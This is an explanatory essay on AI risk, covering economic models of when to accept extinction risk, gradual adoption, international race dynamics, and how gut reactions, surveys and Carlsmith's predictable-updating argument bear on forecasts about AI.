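In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year people use it. The best time to stop using it depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Americans today seem to value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

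One more year of AI therefore brings an expected loss of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and growth of 10%. At first the gain is larger than the loss. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less compared with staying alive. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the loss equals the gain and people should stop using AI.

How soon that happens depends on the utility curve, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures this with a number, γ. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing when γ is 1, but even infinite wealth could add only a limited amount when γ is 2 or more.

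| γ | Years of AI use at 1% annual risk | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction accepted | Risk accepted if the annual risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | None |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | None |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | None |

At a 2% annual risk, the expected loss from a year of AI is worth 12% of a year's consumption from the start, which is more than the 10% gain. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody can currently tell a 1% risk from a 2% one. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* also lets people pause AI to make it safer, and after he corrected an error in his code in 2025, some pauses turned out to be worthwhile.

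In Jones's model, as in Bostrom's analysis, large risks are acceptable if AI lowers death rates, because people are then exchanging one chance of dying for another. How much risk is acceptable therefore depends heavily on whether AI mainly improves medicine or mainly raises incomes. Someone who expects a large rise in income but only modest medical progress has little reason to accept a serious risk of extinction, unless they are poor.

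Jones thinks poor people would reasonably accept more risk, since higher consumption would improve their lives more. But this holds only if they share in the growth. Suppose consumption grows by 10% a year on average, but most of the gain goes to owners of capital and an ordinary worker's consumption grows by 3%. For an American worker with average consumption, the risk from a year of AI would be as bad as losing 6% of consumption, while the gain would be only 3%. That worker should refuse the gamble, even though it looked attractive with 10% growth, so how widely the gains are shared affects how much risk it is reasonable to take.

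### Adopting AI one use at a time

Many of the feared harms would fall short of extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study harms that people discover only over time and can't always undo. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to do serious damage, in which case some industries that have already switched can't switch back. Their example is a school system that has built its teaching around chatbots and then learns that pupils are worse off.

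The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. If no harm appears, people can become more confident and use it more widely. Suppose there is an even chance that AI tutors are harmful, and that any harm would take ten years on average to show. If none has appeared after ten years, the chance that they are harmful drops to 27%, and after twenty years to 12%. Adoption should start in the industries where a mistake would do the least damage, and usually speed up later.

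Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total benefit, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. Companies will tend to adopt the technology too fast because other people bear part of the damage. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation and harms democracy. The best remedy would be a different tax for each industry. If that isn't possible, governments could ban the most dangerous uses until they know more.

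These results depend on the assumption that people learn about a technology's harms at the same speed however few industries use it, which may be wrong for AI. If some harms show up only when millions of people use a product, slow adoption also slows learning. The model also measures benefits as output, so it doesn't separately count patients who die waiting for a treatment. Still, the results suggest that governments don't have to choose one speed for everything. They could approve AI-designed drugs quickly and be slow to let AI run police forces or decide who gets government benefits.

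### Decades of decisions in a few years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the political case against speed. If a century of technical change arrived in ten years, societies would have to make a century's worth of decisions in that decade about new weapons, the ownership of new industries and the rights of new kinds of minds. Parliaments, courts and elections would not become ten times as fast. At that pace, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and 40 years' worth of change would pass between American presidential elections.

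The rules that spread wealth have taken a long time to develop. Alaska paid its first dividend thirteen years after its oil lease sale, which was fast enough for oil. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, the whole transition would take less time than that, and workers might lose their bargaining power before they could use it to get such a law passed.

Speed also makes a small lead more valuable. If two companies are six months apart and technology advances at its usual pace, the second can see what the first has done and catch up. At ten times that pace, six months brings five years' worth of progress. A company or government that far ahead might gain a decisive military or economic advantage before others could respond, so rapid progress is especially worrying to people concerned about coups.

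AI could also help institutions move faster by drafting laws, checking whether a treaty partner was cheating, and explaining a proposal to every voter who asked. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to develop such uses early. AI would help most with work that is slow because it takes a lot of reading and writing. Voters and legislators would still need time to argue, change their minds and come to trust the result. A government that handed that deliberation to AI would be giving up some of the control it was trying to keep.

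### Whether delay helps those who refuse to wait

A slower transition would give institutions more time only if everyone slowed down. If only the careful developers stop, the careless ones will take the lead. Bostrom lists this among many ways a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt their armed forces, which would move AI research into secret military programmes. Computers and methods could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. A state strong enough to enforce a ban could use the same powers against its citizens, and a temporary pause could become permanent.

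*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states that must weigh the advantage of being first against the time they need to make AI safe. A simple example shows why both might choose badly. Suppose the risk of disaster is 5% if both states wait and 15% if either or both rush. They share the benefits of AI equally if both wait or both rush, but a state that rushes alone gets all the benefits.

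| | The other country waits | The other country rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **This country waits** | 47.5 | 0 |
| **This country rushes** | 85 | 42.5 |

The figures are this country's expected share of benefits worth 100. Rushing is better for each country whatever the other does, so both rush, and each ends up with 42.5 instead of the 47.5 it would get if both waited. A country that was sure the other would wait would still rush unless it thought rushing carried a risk of more than about 52%. The example leaves out concern for the other country's people and for future generations, either of which would make waiting more attractive.

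People who favour speed also argue that slowing down would do less for safety than it seems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives their reasons but disputes their conclusion. Research on controlling AI may depend on having advanced systems to study, so a long pause could leave researchers with little new to work on. This supports Bostrom's preference for a late pause more than it supports racing, because a country that raced to the end would have no time to study the system it had just built.

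A pause is easiest to arrange if the leading developer uses part of its lead for safety work. This needs no treaty or new police powers, but it ends when a competitor catches up, and Bostrom puts the present lead at no more than a few months. A longer pause would need an agreement between the United States and China. Bostrom suggests that both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. The 2026 scenario *Plan A* describes a slow path in more detail. Any such agreement would have to survive changes of government and each side's suspicion that the other was cheating.

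Caution in using AI is often less risky than caution in developing it. A country that keeps human judges and police officers while its neighbour automates theirs gives that neighbour little advantage and keeps a check on its own rulers. The choice is harder for armies, because human soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, but a country that relies on them may lose a war against one that has replaced them with machines.

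## What gut reactions are good evidence of

Most people react to the idea of abundant AI before they have thought about taxes or safety research. Suppose a nurse hears that within ten years machines will do nearly all paid work and the state will send everyone a comfortable income. She might think "that will never happen", or she might think "that would be a horrible way to live". Both are gut intuitions, meaning quick judgements or feelings that people reach without explicit reasoning. The first is predictive, so events could prove it wrong, while the second is evaluative and could be right even if everything she heard came true.

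People easily confuse gut reactions about what will happen with gut reactions about what would be good. Someone who hates the idea of life without work may find it comforting to believe it can't happen, and someone who longs for it may stop asking who would pay for it. The two reactions also need different tests, because a good forecasting record is a reason to trust someone's predictions but little help in deciding what is worth wanting.

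### When to trust a feeling about what will happen

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman expected to disagree about when to trust expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, and Kahneman had spent his career showing how confident people go wrong. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the best-known account of the subject, they agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. For example, nurses in one intensive care unit could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

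Such skill develops only when the environment is regular enough for the same signs to go with the same outcomes, and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. The nurses had both, because infected babies show similar signs and test results come back soon.

Long-range political forecasting has neither. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of expert forecasters, who did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the task itself is impossible. They argue that the twentieth century would have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls, but that nobody can know how.

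A rapid transition to abundant AI is an even harder case. Nobody has lived through one, so nobody has practiced judging one, and the feedback would come only once. Past technologies offer some regularities, but people disagree about whether AI will follow them. An economist's feeling that little will change and an engineer's feeling that everything will are therefore both weak evidence, though either person may still have good arguments.

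Feeling certain about a gut reaction doesn't make it better evidence, because confidence depends largely on how coherent a story is. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate. Adding details to a scenario in which robots build factories, prices fall and governments share the proceeds can make it feel more convincing, but each detail makes the whole scenario less likely to come true.

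People can still have good intuitions about parts of the transition:

| Gut prediction | Who has had practice | How soon they find out | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This AI model will get that coding task wrong" | Engineers who use the model every day | Within hours | A lot, until the next model |
| "This hospital won't have the new system running by spring" | Managers who have installed several systems | Within months | Fairly far |
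| "This tax bill won't pass" | Experienced legislators | Within weeks or months | Fairly far |
| "Wages will collapse within twenty years" | Nobody | After decades | Hardly at all |

Experts often fail to notice where their skill ends. Kahneman and Klein's example is a financial analyst who can judge how well a company will do but not whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, an engineer who is usually right about what a model can do may feel just as sure about how voters will respond to it. Skill can also go out of date. An engineer who learned AI's weaknesses two years ago may still be confident about limits that no longer exist.

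An expert's sense that something doesn't fit deserves attention even in new situations. Good doctors notice when a patient's symptoms match no familiar illness, and they start looking for an unusual one. If this year's hiring figures look wrong to a labour economist with thirty years' experience, other economists should investigate, though her feeling isn't evidence of what will happen next.

Kahneman and Klein also recommend Klein's premortem method. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that the plan has failed badly and spend two minutes writing down why. An optimist about AI could imagine that in 2040 machines do most of the work and most people are poor, and explain why. A pessimist could explain why nearly everyone is doing well. Each would then have specific claims to check instead of a general mood.

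### How liking a technology makes it seem safer

Feelings can also distort predictions by linking questions that have little to do with each other. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by consulting one overall feeling about it. They think a technology they like is useful and safe, and one they dislike is useless and dangerous. In reality, riskier technologies tend to be more beneficial, because people seldom put up with something that is both dangerous and useless.

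In the first study, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items, such as cars and pesticides, for risk and benefit. About half of them had only about five seconds for each rating, which left little time to reason. The correlation between the two ratings averaged −0.12 across items without the time limit and −0.37 with it, so students in a hurry were more likely to judge an item safe if they judged it useful.

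In a larger experiment, 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of each. Students who read about nuclear power's good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text gave no new information about benefits.

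The experiment has held up fairly well. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated it with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how far readers changed the judgement that the text didn't cover, on the same ten-point scale:

| What the text described | Change in the other judgement |
|---|---|
| High risks | Benefits fell by 1.01 points |
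| Low risks | Benefits rose by 0.74 points |
| High benefits | Risks fell by 0.62 points |
| Low benefits | Risks fell by 0.14 points, although the theory predicts a rise |

Efendic and colleagues warn that neither study proves that feelings are the cause. Some readers may take "risky" to mean "bad", or reason from one judgement to the other.

Whatever the cause, the same effect could make people optimistic or pessimistic about every aspect of AI. If a woman reads that AI may cure most cancers and likes AI more as a result, she may worry less about concentrated wealth, even though she has learned nothing about whether voters could tax AI's owners. Her brother, who reads first about AI-enabled coups, might come to doubt the cures. If each of them then chooses articles that suit their mood, they could end up disagreeing about medicine, wages and democracy without having found any evidence that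 connects the three.

AI's great benefits and great dangers probably go together, because a system that can do the work of a thousand biologists can probably also do the work of a thousand censors. People who expect very powerful AI therefore have reason to expect more of both. Amodei does, but many people seem to expect mainly one or the other. That can be reasonable, because a single belief can affect both estimates. For example, someone who thinks governments are competent can expect them to spread the benefits and prevent the disasters. A simple check is to write down separate reasons for the estimate of the benefits and the estimate of the dangers. If the only reason someone can give for thinking a coup unlikely is that AI will be good for medicine, their estimate of the danger needs another look.

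The effect is also small. A paragraph of text moved the average rating by about a point at most, and many of the Oregon students didn't change the other rating at all. The effect may explain why people lean one way across unrelated questions, but strong convictions about AI must have other sources too.

### Whether people dislike the future or only dislike change

An evaluative reaction such as "that would be a horrible way to live" can rest on a mistake, even though it can't turn out wrong the way a forecast can. One common mistake is status quo bias, which *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

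A survey asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred what they had, and only 5.8% wanted the reliable service. Unless the two groups had very different needs, many of these people must have preferred their service mainly because they were used to it.

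Bostrom and Ord's test for status quo bias applies to anything that can go up or down. Someone who thinks that raising it and lowering it would both be bad needs to explain why the present level is about the best one. Few of the many possible levels are close to the best, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one happened to be.

Suppose the average worker must work 35 hours a week to keep up a society's standard of living, and AI could cut those hours to 25. The nurse thinks this would be bad because people would lose their sense of purpose. If she doesn't think it would be good to raise them to 45, she has to explain what is special about 35. Many factory workers in the 1870s worked about 60 hours a week, and few of their descendants want to return to those hours.

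Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to answer the test, including these three. She could say that evolution shaped people to need effort, but it can't have fitted them to 35 hours specifically, because the figure has fallen so far in a few generations. She could point to the disruption of changing, since pensions, friendships and daily routines depend on jobs. That is a good reason to go slowly, but the disruption would happen only once and people would keep the free time permanently. She could say that such a large change might turn people into different people, but that is hard to believe of ten hours a week.

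Her best answer is that a shorter working week is risky. Workers have less power to strike when employers need them less, so they could lose more than they gain from the cut. She can argue this without claiming that 35 hours is ideal. But this argument is about power, and it would fail if workers had some other way to protect themselves. Her original worry was about purpose, and for a cut of ten hours that worry looks a lot like status quo bias.

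The test is weaker for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord accept. The best amount of necessary work might be 15 hours a week, as Keynes imagined. In that case 25 hours would be better than 35, but no necessary work at all could be worse than either. So the nurse could be wrong about cutting the first ten hours and still be right to object to full automation.

A second version of the test, the double reversal test, helps with that larger question. In Bostrom and Ord's example, a poison in the water threatens to make everyone less intelligent. A similar example can be made about necessary work. A crop disease forces everyone to work ten extra hours a week to stay fed, and engineers build machines that save ten hours, so people still work 35 hours. Years later the disease dies out, and necessary work is about to fall to 25 hours. Hardly anyone would want the government to bring back the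 disease or scrap the machines. If it is good to keep the machines then, it would probably have been good to build them even without the disease.

Now suppose that the disease adds 35 hours and the machines save 35. When the disease dies out, nobody's work is needed any more. Many people would hesitate at this point, and status quo bias can't easily explain why, because necessary work will disappear if everyone leaves things alone. Their hesitation is better evidence that they value being needed. It also fits the finding that jobs give people company and a routine as well as money.

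The fear of concentrated power does much better on the simple test. Most people who would hate to see a few companies or rulers gain more power would be glad to see them lose some. They don't think the present level is best, so we can't dismiss their fear as mere dislike of change. The same is true of people who object to greater inequality and would welcome less of it.

### Lives that nobody has tried

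Even without status quo bias, people may be unable to judge a life that is very different from their own. The philosopher L. A. Paul makes this argument about becoming a parent in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*. She argues that it is not rational to choose whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like, natural as that seems. This holds whichever way people decide, because nobody can know what having a child will be like for them until they have one.

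In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) gives a more colourful example, in which you have a single chance to become a vampire, with immortality and great strength. All your friends and relatives have already accepted, and they tell you it is wonderful. You can't picture the life yourself, and their advice is hard to use because becoming vampires may have changed what they want. According to *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Paul thinks this possible change in preferences makes the problem doubly serious.

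A society without jobs raises both problems. A bookkeeper who has worked since she was 18 doesn't know how living in one would feel, and the experience would probably change what she cared about. If her grandchildren grew up happy in it, she might wonder whether they had gained a better life or lost the ability to miss what she valued. Paul's argument applies equally to an optimist who pictures himself painting contentedly all day, since he hasn't lived that life either.

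Her critics reply that people usually know something about what a new experience will be like. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that new experiences often resemble familiar ones closely enough for people to estimate how much they would like the new ones. Cath, in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, adds that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees. The bookkeeper has had long holidays, has watched her parents retire, and may once have been unemployed. None of these is the same as living where nobody works, but together they give her some idea of it. She knows far less about the world of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, where technology could change the brain, so her gut reaction to that world should count for less.

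Paul's argument also applies only to choices that depend on how a life would feel. People who have never lived under a ruler whom nobody can remove can still have good reasons to object to one.

### Why descriptions of utopia put people off

Someone who is repelled by a description of an ideal future may be reacting more to the description than to the life it describes. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky reports that he collected descriptions of utopias, wrote some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate them. No description averaged 4 or higher out of 5.

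Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, says utopias sound unappealing because of three problems that are hard to avoid. They sound dull because they leave out conflict and struggle, which make much of life interesting and lead to many friendships. They sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of living. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, and an invented world always seems to lack some of them.

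One of Karnofsky's examples is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. People in its model community work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess, tennis and whatever else they like. Karnofsky agrees that each feature sounds like an improvement for most people. But when he pictures the community as a whole, he sees fake smiles and feels a vague pressure not to complain.

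People gave the highest rating to an abstract description in which everyone is rich and free to live as they choose. It doesn't prescribe how readers would spend their days, but it is hard to picture, so it isn't very inspiring. Writers therefore have to choose between describing a vague future and an off-putting one. This may partly explain why promises of AI abundance so often amount to a list of cures and a lot of money.

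Karnofsky suspects that today's world would have sounded horrible to most people a thousand years ago. A medieval farmer might hear that his descendants would live among strangers, leave their small children with paid carers, send their parents to die in special buildings, and spend their evenings looking at lit panels. All of this is roughly true of many people now, and few of them would change places with him. A reader who recoils from a description of life after full automation might also recoil from an equally short and flat account of their own week.

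### What a gut reaction can notice

None of this means people should ignore their feelings. Bostrom and Ord want to correct biased intuitions, but they still think nobody can assess a large social change without some intuitive judgement. Finucane and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who argued that feelings help people decide faster and more accurately, and that people with certain kinds of brain damage decide worse because they lack these feelings.

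Like the nurses, people can sense that something is wrong before they can explain what it is. Their gut reaction to an argument can be evidence that it left something out. Many people would recoil from Bostrom's simplest calculation about superintelligence, which accepts an enormous risk of extinction, long before they noticed that it leaves out consent and later generations.

Gut reactions also protect people against clever arguments for terrible acts. Suppose the head of an AI company hears a ten-step argument for seizing control of the government. Its steps include that a rival is close to building dangerous AI, that only this company can stop it, and that elections are too slow. Each step sounds about 90% likely, but if the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%. The real chance could be much lower, because people who stand to gain from a conclusion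 are good at finding steps that lead to it. A leader who refuses simply because the plan feels monstrous may be making the right decision, even if they can't rebut the argument. If refusing is a mistake, there may be other ways to deal with the rival, but a mistaken coup could be impossible to undo.

But people have felt the same revulsion at things that were perfectly good. In 1958, 4% of Americans told the polling firm Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and by 2021, 94% did. Many of those who objected in 1958 probably felt that they were protecting something precious, and they would have struggled to name a defensible value behind that feeling. We therefore can't tell whether a reaction is sound from how strong it is.

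Refusing can also be dangerous. People who reject an AI-designed treatment because it feels unnatural may die of the disease. A gut objection should therefore count most against acts that would be hard to reverse and would give somebody power that others couldn't check, and least against a strange way of living that people could try for a year and then leave. For cases in between, the best use of a bad feeling is to start a search for its cause. If people find a neglected value, they can add it to the argument. If they search honestly for a long time and find only that the idea is unfamiliar, the feeling should count for much less.

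### How the public and AI experts feel

Most Americans have mixed or negative feelings about AI's long-run effects. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in the United States in February. Pew Research Center asked what effect AI would have over the next 20 years on society and on them personally:

| Expected effect over 20 years | Negative | Positive | Equally both | Not sure |
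|---|---|---|---|---|
| On society | 40% | 16% | 31% | 13% |
| On them personally | 31% | 23% | 27% | 19% |

Nearly a third expected good and bad effects on society in equal measure. People were more hopeful about their own lives than about society.

Americans have grown more concerned about AI as it has spread. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in June 2025, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% felt more excited than concerned. People in many of the 24 other countries Pew studied were less worried, so familiarity with AI doesn't make everyone feel the same way about it.

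AI experts are much more hopeful. The most detailed comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew surveyed about 1,000 US-based experts, found through AI conferences, and more than 5,000 other adults. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 15% felt more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. The gap is even wider for work, with 73% of experts but 23% of the public expecting AI to improve how people do their jobs (The Next Web, 2026).

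The experts know more about what AI can do, but this may not explain the disagreement, because the two groups may not differ much on that question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, they gave almost the same chance of at least moderate progress by 2030. They seem to disagree more about what would follow for jobs, government and daily life. Building AI systems gives the experts little practice at judging those effects and no quick feedback.

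The experts also differ from the public in that they chose to work on AI, many earn a good living from it, and most are men. Pew Research Center found that women were more negative than men about AI's future, but this gender difference can explain only part of the gap. Men are about half of the public, so even if the 17% of the public who were positive were all men, only about 34% of men would have been positive. That is still far below the experts' 56%.

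The public could still be wrong. Many people may have been thinking of fake videos and irritating chatbots when they answered, not of cheap cures or full automation. Their answers also combine the two kinds of gut reaction. One person may have said "negative" because she expects a few owners to take everything, and another because he expects a comfortable life without work and hates the idea. New evidence that taxes would spread the wealth could change her mind but not his. Researchers could separate the two reactions by asking people how likely it is that everyone would share in the wealth, and then whether they would want to live in a world where everyone did.

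## Making gut feelings and stated probabilities agree

A nurse might say there is an 80% chance that machines will do most paid work by 2045, and then sign a 30-year mortgage without asking how she would repay it if they did. She accepts the argument for this forecast but still feels that life will go on much as it does now. She may feel this way because she has unspoken doubts about the argument, or only because 2045 is a long way off.

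The main philosophical treatment of this gap is *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. When Carlsmith first heard about the dangers of AI, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether they were like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the arguments strong enough to take seriously, but he couldn't picture what they described. Late one night he asked a colleague how to imagine AI killing everyone, and the colleague answered "whirling knives". At the time, he took his lack of fear as a sign that the arguments might be wrong.

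He now gives that sign less weight, because people have weak feelings about many things they have every reason to expect. Everybody knows they will die, but a patient who hears that she has months left may feel she is learning it for the first time. Carlsmith also noticed his own feelings change in response to something he already expected. In 2023 he read about an experiment in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. This made him feel he was more likely to be living in a simulation. But he had already believed a friend who told him months earlier that such experiments were coming, so the paper should hardly have changed his mind.

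Some people stay calm about AI because they avoid thinking about its risks, so their calm is poor evidence of safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) admits that he resisted thinking about extinction because he feared he might feel obliged to act. He wondered how he could face his small grandson if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to prevent it. He has since started reading about the risk but is still too uncertain to argue for any particular view.

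### A bet that exposes the gap

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be. In Carlsmith's main example, a woman has an 80% credence that a future AI model will be "scary smart". She puts the chance of doom, his word for an existential catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, at 50% if the model is scary smart and 10% if it isn't. Her total is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

Now suppose she answers while the model is still only an idea. The danger feels remote, so she guesses 20% with a scary smart model and 10% without one, which gives

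0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18

If the model did arrive, though, she would be frightened and her credence in doom would jump to 50%.

Someone could make money from her, if we ignore the problem of collecting on a bet about doom. Suppose a stranger offers her $30 for a ticket that obliges her to pay him $100 if doom occurs, with the sale going ahead only if the model is scary smart. She agrees, because she thinks the ticket would then be worth $20. The model arrives and is scary smart, and she now thinks the ticket is worth $50. If the stranger offers to sell it back to her for $45, she will think it a bargain and buy it, and she will have lost $15 whether or not doom follows.

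She loses nothing if the model isn't scary smart, because the sale never happens. But the stranger can add a small bet in which she wins 25 cents if the model is scary smart and pays $1 if it isn't. At her 80% credence those odds are fair, so she has no reason to refuse, and with the bet added she loses money whatever happens.

### How much a credence can be expected to grow

She could have avoided this by following a rule of probability: today's credence must equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. This also limits how far she can expect a credence to rise. Let p be her credence today and q the chance that it will grow to at least x times p. In all other cases her later credence is at least zero, so

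p ≥ q · x · p, and therefore q ≤ 1/x

Nobody should think their credence is more than 50% likely to double, or more than 10% likely to grow tenfold. The woman in the example thinks her credence is 80% likely to rise from 18% to 50%, but she should think this at most 36% likely, since 18 is 36% of 50.

The limit covers every change of mind over a lifetime, so someone at 1% today should be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. It also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% gives survival a 0.01% chance, so they must think it at most 1% likely that they will ever drop to 99%.

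Carlsmith uses the rule against people who wait for a signal before they worry. Suppose a man puts the probability of doom below 0.1% because no leading journal has published the argument for it. He admits there is a 10% chance that one will within ten years, and that this would raise his probability above 1%. Then his probability should already be above 0.1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

### Why worry can still rise predictably

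Carlsmith argues that people can sometimes predict which way their mind will change without breaking the rule, though some take the rule to forbid this. He uses an example he credits to Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, she will pass a sign saying so after a mile. If there is one, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill her. She therefore puts her chance of dying at 80% of 10%, or 8%.

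After a mile there is an 80% chance that she has seen no sign and her credence rises to 10%, and a 20% chance that she has seen the sign and her credence falls to zero. The average is still 8%. She will probably become more worried, even though she expects to survive. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive and likely to be safe can likewise expect to worry more as it approaches and less after it arrives.

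But the expected rise is only two percentage points. If she passes the place where the sign would have been and suddenly feels she has a 50% chance of dying, she has either seen something she didn't expect or failed to take her earlier estimate seriously.

This pattern also depends on the woman being unable to hear how big the waterfall is until she is close. When good evidence arrives early, people should usually expect it to support what they already believe. Carlsmith therefore asks people who think doom is unlikely what they expect will reassure them over the next few years, such as a slowdown in AI progress or better ways of seeing what happens inside a model. If they secretly expect to become much more worried instead, their stated probability of doom is probably too low.

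His own estimate failed this check. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build sufficiently capable AI agents by then at 65%. If nearly all the danger came from those agents, his figures implied a risk of about 8% once they existed. But when he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more scared than an 8% risk would warrant. He soon more than doubled his estimate, and by his own rule he should have thought such an increase at most 50% likely. He allows that new evidence may have justified some of the change, but thinks he may simply have been wrong in 2021.

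### The same arithmetic for hope

The rule applies equally to optimists. Suppose a man thinks there is a 70% chance of abundant AI by 2045, and feels 90% sure that everyone would then share in the gains. His credence in shared abundance is 63%. He then imagines that abundant AI has arrived, his office has closed, the owners of the AI companies have just paid for a campaign that defeated a new tax, and no cheques have come. He thinks he would then put the chance that everyone will share in the gains at only 50%. If he trusts that judgement, his credence in shared abundance today should be 70% of 50%, or 35%.

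His hope can rise predictably, as the woman's worry does in the boat. If he becomes certain of abundance after seeing better models, his credence in shared abundance should rise from 35% to 50%. So should his credence in abundance that a few people keep for themselves, because better models are not evidence about taxes or voters. If an impressive product launch raises his hope to 80%, he has wrongly treated it as evidence that the abundance will be shared.

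Pessimists can make the opposite mistake. A woman might give shared abundance a 5% chance, but say that a binding law granting every citizen shares in AI companies would raise it to 50%. Those numbers are consistent only if she thinks such a law is at most 10% likely. If she would give the law a 30% chance when asked directly, she should give shared abundance at least 15%.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts and other forecasters, provides real figures for the same exercise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A reader who accepts these figures, thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and treats all other outcomes as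 slow progress should put the risk at 3.6%. If rapid progress then arrives, she should move to 10%, even if nothing frightening has happened yet.

The panel's hopes also depend on the scenario. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a forecast that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy. At a 20% chance of rapid progress, that is an expected gain of two years. An optimist who counts on all ten ignores the 80% chance that progress will be slower.

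### Whether the later feeling deserves trust

The rule works only if the later self responds sensibly to evidence, which it may not. A man who is afraid of flying knows that once he is on the plane he will feel sure it is about to crash. He shouldn't raise his estimate of the risk a week before the flight, because he will learn nothing about aircraft by boarding. Someone could say the same about people who panic when they see a powerful AI system.

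Carlsmith agrees that this is a judgement call. He usually trusts his future self more because his future self will have seen how things turned out, and he would defer to a calmer future self as readily as to a more frightened one. He also notes that people can react too little to an event when it happens. An AI system winning a mathematics contest may not seem like the event they once feared, because they still have the same flat and the same back pain when they hear the news.

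His reply works better for questions about what AI can do than for questions about who will own it or whether a parliament could tax it. Unlike the nervous flyer with his plane, a person who has used a very capable AI system has learned something about what it can do. She has learned much less about ownership and taxation, so a surge of fear or hope about them deserves less trust.

Feelings also swing from day to day. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for doom seems to need too many specific events. Regular swings don't fit the rule. Under this rule, a credence of 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of reaching 30%, and a credence of 30% has at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%. The chance of ten complete swings is therefore below 0.5%, but many people would expect that many in a few months. Grace suggested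 to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and give whatever number fits that part. If so, an average of the numbers from several days should be better than any one of them.

### Very small numbers

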